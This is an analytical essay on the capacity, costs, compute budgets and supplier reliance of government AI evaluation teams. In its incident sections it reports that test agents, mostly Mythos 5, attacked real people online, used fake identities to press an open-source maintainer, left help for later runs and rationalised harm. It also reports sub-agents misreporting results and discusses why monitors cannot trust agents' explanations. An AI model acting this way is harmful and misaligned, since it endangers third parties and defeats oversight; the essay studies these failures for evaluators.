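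On the Toronto question, the agent tried a few ways to detect a change in the data, failed, and argued that no method of that kind could work. A mistake like this could be dangerous in an evaluation. An agent might try a few ways to get a model to design a weapon, fail, and write a thorough report concluding that the model can't design one. Even if the report were honest and reproducible, its conclusion could be wrong, and a reviewer who checked only the code and the statistics would miss the error.

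The agent seems to have been honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it had hidden or distorted results to make its papers more convincing. Its sub-agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. But it saved an access token in one project's code repository, and anyone who found the token could use it to get into a system. A government team would have to check for access tokens before sharing any code.

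The test covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed that some of their team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A repeat of the Toronto question with GPT-5.6 Sol used more realistic data but had mostly the same faults, and it spent its whole budget in just over two days. Newer models may do better, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

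### More code and more finished work

Coding agents have a much longer record in software companies than AI research assistants have anywhere. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 to double output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the product. By April 2026, the average active developer wrote 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

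Not all of the rise was due to AI. To isolate its effect, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Most of this gain built up over months of use, after a jump of about 12% when a developer first adopted the tools. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The company paid for unlimited use and encouraged experiments, so He et al. consider their figures an upper bound for the industry.

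Human reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers reviewed 84%. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often than before, which is some evidence that quality didn't fall.

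That evidence would be less reassuring to an evaluation team, because a faulty scorer can be harder to notice than a broken product. A team that lets human review decline in the same way could publish wrong scores for months.

More code doesn't always mean more finished software either. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved code changes) by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, developers who used the tools started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. App marketplaces gained a moderate number of new apps, but overall app use didn't increase.

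Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the parts of the process that still depend on people. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra AI effort can do little to replace missing human effort. Economists often describe such a relationship with a formula in which A is AI effort, H is human effort and Y is output. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weight on each kind of effort, it is:

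Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1, Y is also 1. Raising A to 2.8, the equivalent of 180% more commits, increases Y by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would increase Y by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but similar weights would also produce a low ceiling.

For an evaluation team, a new test or a batch of transcripts is like a commit, and a finding that officials can act on is like a release. A team that counts tests will probably overestimate how much its coding agents have helped. Evaluation teams may still gain more from them than most companies do, because much of their code is new. At the company studied by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

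### A measured gain in the multiplier formula

The estimate of 1.46 can replace the invented speed-up, s, in the multiplier formula, M = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s + a·c). Here a is the share of the team's work that is engineering, and c is the extra checking that AI-written code needs. Nobody has published a value of c for an evaluation team, so the table compares no extra checking with 10%.

| Engineering as a share of the team's work | M with no extra checking | M with 10% extra checking |
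|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| 80% | 1.34 | 1.21 |

These gains are much smaller than the 3.1 in the earlier example, which assumed that tools did 80% of the work 20 times faster. Coding agents would slow the team down if extra checking took more than about 32% of the original time.

A small gain can still be worth paying for. For a team of 40 that spends half its time on engineering, an M of 1.12 is like having almost five more people, who would cost about $1.7 million a year at IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee. By April 2026, developers in the study by He and colleagues were each using $856 worth of Claude Code a month. At that rate, the tools would cost about $411,000 a year for the whole team, which wouldn't have to compete with private companies to recruit extra staff.

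The formula also leaves out work that the team would never have done by hand. AISI's staff would probably not have found the five-step attack on their platform in a routine review, and few teams would hold 1,500 conversations with a model themselves to see how it behaves. An assistant that makes such work possible may be worth more than one that saves a few hours on a familiar task, if someone has time to check what it finds.

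## The compute, time and supervision that automated testing needs

Even when software runs the tests, someone has to pay for the computing, the developer has to give the team access to the model for long enough, and staff have to keep the agents under control. All of this gets harder as models improve and agents keep trying for longer. An agent that works for days costs much more to test than one that gives up after ten minutes, and it has more chances to do something the team never intended.

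### Token budgets

An agent uses tokens at every step to read the conversation so far, reason about it, issue a command and read the result. A token budget caps the total for a run. When an agent reaches the cap, the run ends and usually counts as a failure, even if the agent was one step from the answer.

In 2026, AISI tested models at many token budgets instead of one and reported the results in *More compute, more capability*. On AISI's self-contained hacking tasks, success rates rose steadily with the budget. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only once they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. On public tests of software engineering, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, a health-care test, however, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra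 tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when it gets no clear feedback.

AISI also compared the tokens agents need with the time a skilled person would take. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it looked at the cheapest successful run by any agent. The relationship follows a power law:

T = k·hᵇ

AISI estimates that the number of tokens a task needs is proportional to the time it takes a human, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. As a rough guide, AISI says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions.

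The guide rises faster than the formula. Even if b is 1, a 40-hour week needs only 40 times as many tokens as an hour, or 120 million if an hour takes 3 million. The guide would fit better if the exponent described how human time rises with tokens instead of the reverse. AISI's examples don't show which reading is right. No model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. On a test by the research group Epoch, a model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. On either reading, long tasks need far more than the 2.5 million tokens per task that AISI previously allowed. The pattern is based only on hacking and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a good deal around it.

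A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, the ones that separate the newest models from older ones. AISI measures progress by time horizon, as METR does, but at an 80% success rate. The best models have a time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

The budget also changes how fast models seem to be improving. With the smaller budget, AISI had estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If the horizon for those models also doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget, it would double about every 2.9 months with the larger one. A government that planned its defences around the 4.7-month figure would then have less time than it thought.

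AISI kept the cap low so that it could compare new results with old ones. In May 2026, ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported that without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. The longest task in the set took a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure extrapolates beyond the data unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

AISI now tests models at several token budgets, with very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point beyond which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. Staff have to exceed this budget at least once to find it. AISI hopes to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones, but still describes this as an open question.

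Stronger models also make tests obsolete sooner. After Claude Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI built a series of harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have already solved the hardest of them in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Specialists will have to build another range, and testing models on it will probably take more tokens.

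### What large test runs cost

A community article on the AI platform Hugging Face, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), collects the costs of some large public tests:

| Test | What one evaluation covers | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | One agent on a set of everyday research tasks | Up to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent on 75 machine-learning competitions | $5,500 |
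| PaperBench | One agent reproducing 20 research papers | $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine tests | $40,000 |

The leaderboard's $40,000 paid for 21,730 attempts, or less than $2 each. But its organisers ran each combination of model and test only once, and eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. On one test, an agent scored 60% on a single run but 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs.

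Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. On the same set of web tasks, one agent scored 40% for $1,577, while another, with a different model and different scaffolding, scored 42% for $171. In a separate comparison, changing the agent's set-up altered the cost of identical tasks by a factor of 33. High spending is therefore poor evidence that a team has drawn out a model's full ability. AISI's curves apply when an agent can use extra tokens well, and staff may have to improve the scaffolding before it can.

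At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, running each of AISI's 78 hacking tasks ten times would cost about $10,000 if every run reached a cap of 2.5 million tokens. With a cap of 50 million, it would cost $195,000. Testing 17 new models a year at the higher cap would cost $3.3 million, more than a fifth of CAISI's roughly $15 million, and would cover only one area of risk.

The true cost would be lower, because many runs end early when the agent succeeds. Prices also vary widely between models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* lists one at $15 per million input tokens and another at 10 cents. A developer might waive its fees for a test before release. AISI's access to public supercomputers is of limited help, because it can run only open-weight models there and most leading models are closed.

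Even $195,000 is only just over half of IFP's estimate of a technical employee's annual cost. A well-funded government can therefore buy enough computing to keep up with several new models, but for a body with CAISI's budget, larger token budgets would soon compete with salaries for money.

### Time with the model

Money can't do much to shorten a single long run, because each step depends on the one before. An attempt takes 24 hours in MLE-Bench and 12 hours in PaperBench. A team can run many attempts at once, but only as fast as the developer's servers respond. The 780 runs in the example could use up to 39 billion tokens, which would take 13 and a half days at 2 million tokens a minute, or less than three days at 10 million.

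Published evaluations by governments rarely mention how long the team had the model, but AISI's 2024 schedule allowed one to two weeks for light testing and up to several weeks for a full investigation. In a two-week window, 13 and a half days of testing would leave half a day to check and interpret the results. If staff then found a broken tool or a loophole in the scoring, they would have no time to repeat the runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that evaluations are growing longer while rapid releases leave less time for them.

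More staff or faster software can't extend the testing window, because the developer controls access. Politics can also interfere with access. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked two developers to withhold new models from British testers.

### Stopping early with optstop

Teams can save money and time by avoiding unnecessary repeat runs. Evaluators usually fix the number of runs in advance, but some results become clear much sooner than others. Assuming the runs are independent, estimating a pass rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 384 runs if the true rate is 50%, but only about 73 if it is 95%. A fixed plan of 200 runs would be too short in the first case and longer than necessary in the second.

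AISI's optstop is an open-source tool that works with Inspect and decides during the evaluation when to stop. As results arrive, it calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true performance. It stops sampling if either of two things happens:

- The interval becomes as narrow as the team requested.
- The interval stops changing, so further runs would add little.

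If neither happens, the evaluation continues as originally planned. The tool applies these rules both to repeats of a single task and to whole groups of tasks, such as all the tasks one model attempts with one token budget. A hierarchical Bayesian model combines the results, estimating a separate success rate for each task while also drawing on the other tasks in the group. This lets optstop handle tasks with different numbers of runs. The tasks have to come in random order, because an evaluation that began with all the easy ones might stop with too high a score.

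Pilditch, in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested optstop on an evaluation of 200 items with ten runs each, in nine settings that combined three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. The data came from public tests of mathematics, science and writing, including MATH, GPQA Diamond and WritingBench. The tool removed between 57% and 97% of the 2,000 planned trials, and the overall conclusions matched those of the full evaluation.

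In these tests a model usually answers a question in one go, so the savings may not carry over to agents that work for hours. A team that can afford only 20 agent tasks with five runs each has 100 runs. At a pass rate near 50%, the margin of error after all 100 would still be almost ten points either way, so a team that planned to stop once the margin reached five points would never stop early on that basis. AISI says evaluations with fewer planned trials may save a smaller share, but that dropping even a few expensive runs can be worthwhile. Dropping 20 runs of 50 million tokens each would save $5,000 at the price assumed above.

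Other methods of shortening tests have saved much less on agent tests than on question sets. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers have cut the computing for some question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 without much change in how models rank. The best reduction for agent tests was a factor of 2 to 3.5. Optstop's savings range from a factor of 2.3 to 33. The comparison is loose, because the other methods select tasks to preserve a ranking, while optstop is meant to preserve the scores. Still, I expect the savings on long agent runs to fall nearer the bottom of optstop's range.

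Optstop reduces the number of runs but not the tokens each run needs. If a team raises its budget per run from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, each run can cost up to 20 times as much. The total bill could then be up to 8.6 times the old one if Optstop removed 57% of the runs, or up to 0.6 times if it removed 97%.

The main danger in stopping early is missing rare successes. A model that can carry out an attack in 1% of attempts has a 61% chance of failing all of the first 50, and a team that stopped there would record no ability. Optstop reduces this risk by requiring more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. A team can also try the tool on finished evaluations, or have it report what it would have saved while the full test continues. Running it on old agent logs would take little compute and would show how much it saves on long runs.

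### AISI's incident of July 2026

Larger budgets give an agent more time to look for ways to complete its task, including ways its operators never considered. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

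| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

A Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions as part of one sustained effort. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, but AISI admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

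One agent also left public messages and materials that agents in later runs found and used. This is a statistical problem as well as a security one, because evaluators normally assume that runs are independent. If an agent can leave help for the next one, a later success may not reflect what the model can do from a fresh start, and repeating the test no longer averages out chance in the usual way.

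The activity began on Saturday 25 July. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. By then, the agents had been active for up to three days.

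AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would, so this was not a sandbox escape. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Such settings were common in frontier evaluations. The four incidents that Anthropic found in its own transcripts all came from evaluations built by the same outside partner. A check for accidental connections could have prevented those incidents but not AISI's, because AISI's connection was deliberate.

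AISI identified several causes:

- The agents pursued a difficult goal persistently.
- In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions.
- AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, because it hadn't been clear that such instructions were necessary.
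- AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough.

The faulty instructions show a weakness of unattended testing, in which software repeats the same mistake until someone checks. A specialist working through the challenge by hand would probably have noticed that the intended route was missing.

### The pause and the new controls

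AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and a review of how it designs evaluations, including checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most evaluation activity. Several AISI teams had worked on the changes with support from the NCSC, and more work remained.

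The pause lasted about nine weeks, long enough for three new models to come out at the 2026 pace. AISI published results on 28 September on how GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulated attacks, so some cyber testing did continue.

The new controls can also affect the results. If an agent can't reach a website that a real attacker would use, the test may understate what the model can do. If a monitor blocks an action halfway through a run, the unfinished attempt is neither a clear success nor a clear failure. AISI says it wants to keep the tests realistic while restricting the agents, but someone will have to decide which connections each new range needs.

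In August, AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review and was still deciding the review's scope. The review does not appear to have been published. METR (2026) published a security update on 31 August, but it was about METR's own systems. An initial scan of METR's evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Why the agents' own reasoning is a poor safeguard

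AISI also investigated why Mythos 5 acted as it did, and published the results on 23 October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). AISI recreated the evaluation in a simulation so that the model could attack without affecting anyone. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

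The researchers repeatedly edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate didn't fall, according to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. This suggests that better instructions alone might not have prevented the incident, at least with this model.

In a separate analysis, Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of replays. Every replay began at a point that had already led to an attack, so the 83% doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in general. AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 original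 runs, or 21%. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other developers, though these were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

The main lesson for supervision is that a monitor can't rely on the agent's explanation, as Anthropic also found when it tested its own monitors. Staff can't rely on asking the model whether an action would do harm either, since Mythos 5 could answer correctly and still attack. In a post accompanying the study, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, which is some reason to think automated monitoring can help. But AISI had tested the model without the safeguards Anthropic uses for general release.

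### How many people a run needs

AISI's incident suggests that someone must be able to intervene at any hour, at least during the riskiest tests. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people once holidays are included. In the earlier example of a team of 40 with a multiplier of 3.1, assigning five people to this duty would reduce coverage from 125 models a year to 109, still far more than the team could manage by hand.

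However, one person can't follow hundreds of agents, so the person on duty would depend on an automated monitor. False alarms are a serious problem in long runs. If a monitor wrongly flags one action in 1,000 and each run contains 500 actions, about 39% of runs would set off at least one false alarm. Across 780 runs, staff would face roughly 390 false alarms, which would take 65 hours to check at ten minutes each. If the monitor automatically blocked every flagged action, it would needlessly disrupt about 39% of runs.

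A team can reduce this work by matching supervision to risk. A science quiz that a model takes without tools needs hardly any supervision, and an agent in a network with no outside connection needs less than one on the open internet. AISI said it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. But a government most needs its own team for the most dangerous tests, which also require the least restricted models.

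Reading whole runs afterwards isn't a practical substitute. At the reading speed assumed for the 13-million-token run that Transect's developers analysed, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read a 50-million-token run, which is more than a working year. AISI used automated scanning and expert analysis to review its 122 runs, and has been auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour. It could also call on a security team and the NCSC. A body with a few dozen staff might have noticed the activity later, and would have had to take more of its people away from testing to deal with it.

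Staffing doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of runs, but the riskiest runs need specialists before, during and after. Much of this work stays the same however many evaluations a team runs, so a large institute can spread it over many evaluations more easily than a small one can. Stopping all testing for nine weeks would take up about 17% of any team's year, although AISI paused only part of its work.

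### AISI's defence of such tests

AISI argues that it exists to discover this kind of behaviour before developers deploy more capable models widely, so it doesn't regard the incident as a reason to stop. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told The Indian Express that identifying new behaviour and sharing the findings was what the government had set AISI up to do.

The developers learned of a serious problem in their models, and other evaluators could check their own systems. Running the test many times mattered, because if AISI had kept only a random tenth of its 122 runs, it would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten bad runs. A team that stops early because its pass rates are precise enough could miss behaviour like this.

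But AISI discovered the behaviour by exposing people who had never agreed to take part, without monitoring designed for the purpose. The later investigation reproduced it in a simulation, where no outsider was at risk. AISI can reply that it knew what to simulate only because of the real incident, and that a model may behave differently if it thinks its targets are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. Evaluators who accept that advice have much less reason to let an agent reach real people to find out how it would treat them.

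## Relying on the tested companies for tools and access

AISI and CAISI test models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and many of the best LLM judges, auditors and coding agents run on models from the same companies. This creates supplier reliance, in which the company under test also provides something the team needs. It may supply the model behind a judge, early access to its next release, or money for research. Supplier reliance carries four risks:

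- Loss of service: the model behind a tool becomes unavailable, perhaps halfway through an evaluation.
- Weaker bargaining power: the team drops a demand or a criticism because it fears losing access.
- Leakage: the company learns secret test content from the prompts its model receives.
- Regulatory capture: officials come to serve the industry's interests, through money, contracts or the prospect of a job.

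### What the companies have promised

In 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then responsible for AISI, signed memoranda with four developers. All four memoranda are public, voluntary and not legally binding.

Google DeepMind made the firmest promise of the four companies. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months, it will give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. Anthropic agreed to continue its research with AISI on capabilities and security risks in the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). The other two agreements are more tentative. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions a possible new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, and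 OpenAI describes the memorandum's contents as "non-binding commitments to explore". Cohere is a Canadian developer, and the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions possible joint research.

None of the four memoranda specifies how long before a release AISI will receive a model, whether it will get a version without safeguards, or how much notice a company must give before ending access. They also don't cover the models AISI uses as tools, or stop a company from learning from AISI's tests. Google DeepMind's memorandum has a data clause, but it concerns privacy. The memoranda allow for separate binding agreements, which may settle some of these points in private.

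Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is keeping its promises. In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 3. Narayan replied for the government that it doesn't give a running commentary on the models being tested (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Microsoft made agreements with AISI and CAISI in 2026. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists the research topics but no terms of access. Microsoft will develop evaluation methods and datasets with CAISI and NIST, according to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow testing in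 classified environments, and developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI's older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The Australian Government (2026) also has a memorandum with Anthropic.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

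On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. One member of the House of Lords said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic said in a post, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), that it would begin restoring access the next day.

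The two sides disagreed about the cause. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* quotes David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, accusing Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety when officials asked it to fix a flaw that let people bypass the model's safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that the flaw was less serious than Sacks suggested.

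AISI had tested both models before their launch. The models were also new, so few teams can have built tools on them. A similar order against a model that a team had used for months would do more damage.

The team of 40 in the earlier example covers 125 models a year with its tools and 40 without them. If it lost the tools for 19 days, it would cover about four fewer models, a small loss over a year. But the outage could fall in the two weeks before a release. Eight people who were relying on the tools to do a person-year of work in that time would finish only about a third of it.

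The team would probably switch to another model. Inspect makes this easy, but a new judge makes different mistakes, so the team has to validate it. Most of the work in validation is human labelling (67 hours for 400 transcripts in the earlier example), but the team could reuse those labels to test a spare judge in advance with little extra work. After switching, it would also have to mark the whole evaluation again so that the same judge marks every transcript. For 10,000 transcripts of 20,000 tokens each, that would cost about $1,000 at $5 per million tokens.

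Staff build their working habits and scaffolding around coding agents and research assistants, so replacing one would be harder than replacing an LLM judge. Both are also more vulnerable to a partial shutdown. If a developer responded to a security incident by switching off its model's ability to use tools, an LLM judge could still read transcripts, but a coding agent could do very little.

The team's own government can also interrupt its access to tools. By May 2026, the White House had been in dispute with Anthropic for months, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that officials were drafting guidance to let agencies get around a government designation of the company and adopt its new models. CAISI's testing partnership with Anthropic continued throughout. An American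 team could therefore be allowed to test a company's models and still struggle to use them as tools.

Access could also suffer from a shortage of computing power. Officials reportedly worried that Anthropic didn't have enough to offer Mythos to some 70 more companies without hindering the government's own use of it. Slow service would disrupt a team with a two-week testing window almost as much as a suspension.

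### American review before British access

AISI lost early access to some new models in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, the first time it had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Three weeks later, news outlets reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company had confirmed the request when that article was published. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a US official told Politico that the government wanted to review new models and secure American systems before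 sharing the models with partners.

AISI kept access to some models. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October, according to The Indian Express, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this would continue, but said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement was.

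Even if AISI eventually gets every model, it has less time for testing when it goes second. The American broadcaster KEYT reported that in June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government review 30 days before release. If the US review took three weeks of those 30 days, AISI would have nine days left. Under its 2024 schedule, that would be enough for light automated tests but not for a standard round.

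American policy was hard to predict in 2026. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Within days, Sacks publicly warned against such restrictions (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that companies would also need approval for the lists of partners that get their most powerful cyber models, though an official insisted that participation was voluntary. Semafor reported that the administration was keeping its framework for testing models private.

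The technology deal between Britain and the US, set out in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, gave Britain some diplomatic protection. It includes a partnership between CAISI and AISI and an exchange of staff, but it didn't prevent the reported request in September. A British team relies on the US government as well as its suppliers, and a good relationship with Anthropic or OpenAI can't remove that risk.

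### Whether reliance weakens a team's hand

In the Lords debate in June, one member said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that could reveal how to make dangerous substances. The member said Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister didn't dispute this, but replied that AISI had tested the models and that the government had advised companies on how to defend themselves.

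If this account is right, AISI's findings didn't stop the release. But AISI's reliance on Anthropic may have had little effect on that outcome, since AISI could not have delayed the launch even if it had used no Anthropic products. Developers were refusing access long before AI tools mattered much. Rowe's *MPs on AI* recounts that in 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite an agreement at the 2023 AI summit.

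A better test is whether a team publishes findings that its supplier won't like. In its August report on its July incident, AISI named Mythos 5 as the model behind most of the unsanctioned actions. Anthropic then left AISI out of testing for Mythos 5.1. This may not have been retaliation, since Anthropic said that no organisation outside the US had access to that model, and the White House's policy offers another explanation. In October AISI published a more detailed and more critical study of Mythos 5, so fear of losing access evidently didn't silence it. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and outsiders couldn't tell if a team had softened or dropped findings.

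The companies also need the institutes. Microsoft said that testing for national security risks depends on expertise that only bodies like AISI and CAISI have. Gizmodo reported in 2026 that OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI about a week before the White House gave some of CAISI's work to another group. A company that wants customers to trust its models has a reason to stay on good terms with a respected tester.

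Relying on a tested company's AI tools gives that company extra influence over the government team. Filters and refusals can stop a model from working as an auditor or judge, so the team may have to ask the company to relax them for its most sensitive tests. The company can later withdraw this exemption, which ordinary customers don't get.

### What a judge reveals to its supplier

An LLM judge usually receives the answer and the rubric along with the question, while a model under test receives only the question. CAISI gives its reviewer models the intended solution because this makes them more reliable. If a reviewer runs on a company's servers, the company receives the answer key. An auditor model's prompts reveal what bad behaviour the team is looking for and how the team tries to provoke it. AISI's tests for sabotage of safety research used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor, so the test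 instructions went to a model made by one of the companies AISI evaluates.

It isn't publicly known whether any developer has trained a model on a government's secret tests. This might happen by accident if stored prompts ended up in training data, and the team would see only a higher score, which looks like progress. The team could try to detect it by comparing that score with the score on a second set of equally hard questions that no company's model has been given. But with 100 questions in each set and scores near 50%, the scores would have to differ by more than about 14 percentage points to stand out from chance, or about seven with 400 questions in each. Writing several hundred extra questions would take specialists a long time, and the team could use them on a closed model only once, because that would expose them too.

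Some leakage is deliberate, because a company can't repair a weakness without knowing what it is. AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Beaumont. After a repair, the same attacks no longer provide much evidence of safety, because the company may have blocked only those attacks. A team that found 60 attacks could report 40, use the other 20 to test whether the repair worked more generally, and then report those as well. However, this would leave 20 known weaknesses open in the meantime.

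CAISI's agreements seem to offer stronger protection, since testing in a classified environment presumably keeps the questions on government machines. Microsoft's agreement with CAISI also provides for jointly developed datasets. These may well improve evaluation in general, but CAISI couldn't use them as secret tests of Microsoft's own models.

### Money, contracts and careers

Developers help fund the Alignment Project, an AISI programme that pays for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and AISI announced another £12 million in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the project, as do public bodies and charities.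 At its launch, the project offered grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits (Government Transformation's *UK leads global push on safe AI with £15m Alignment Project*).

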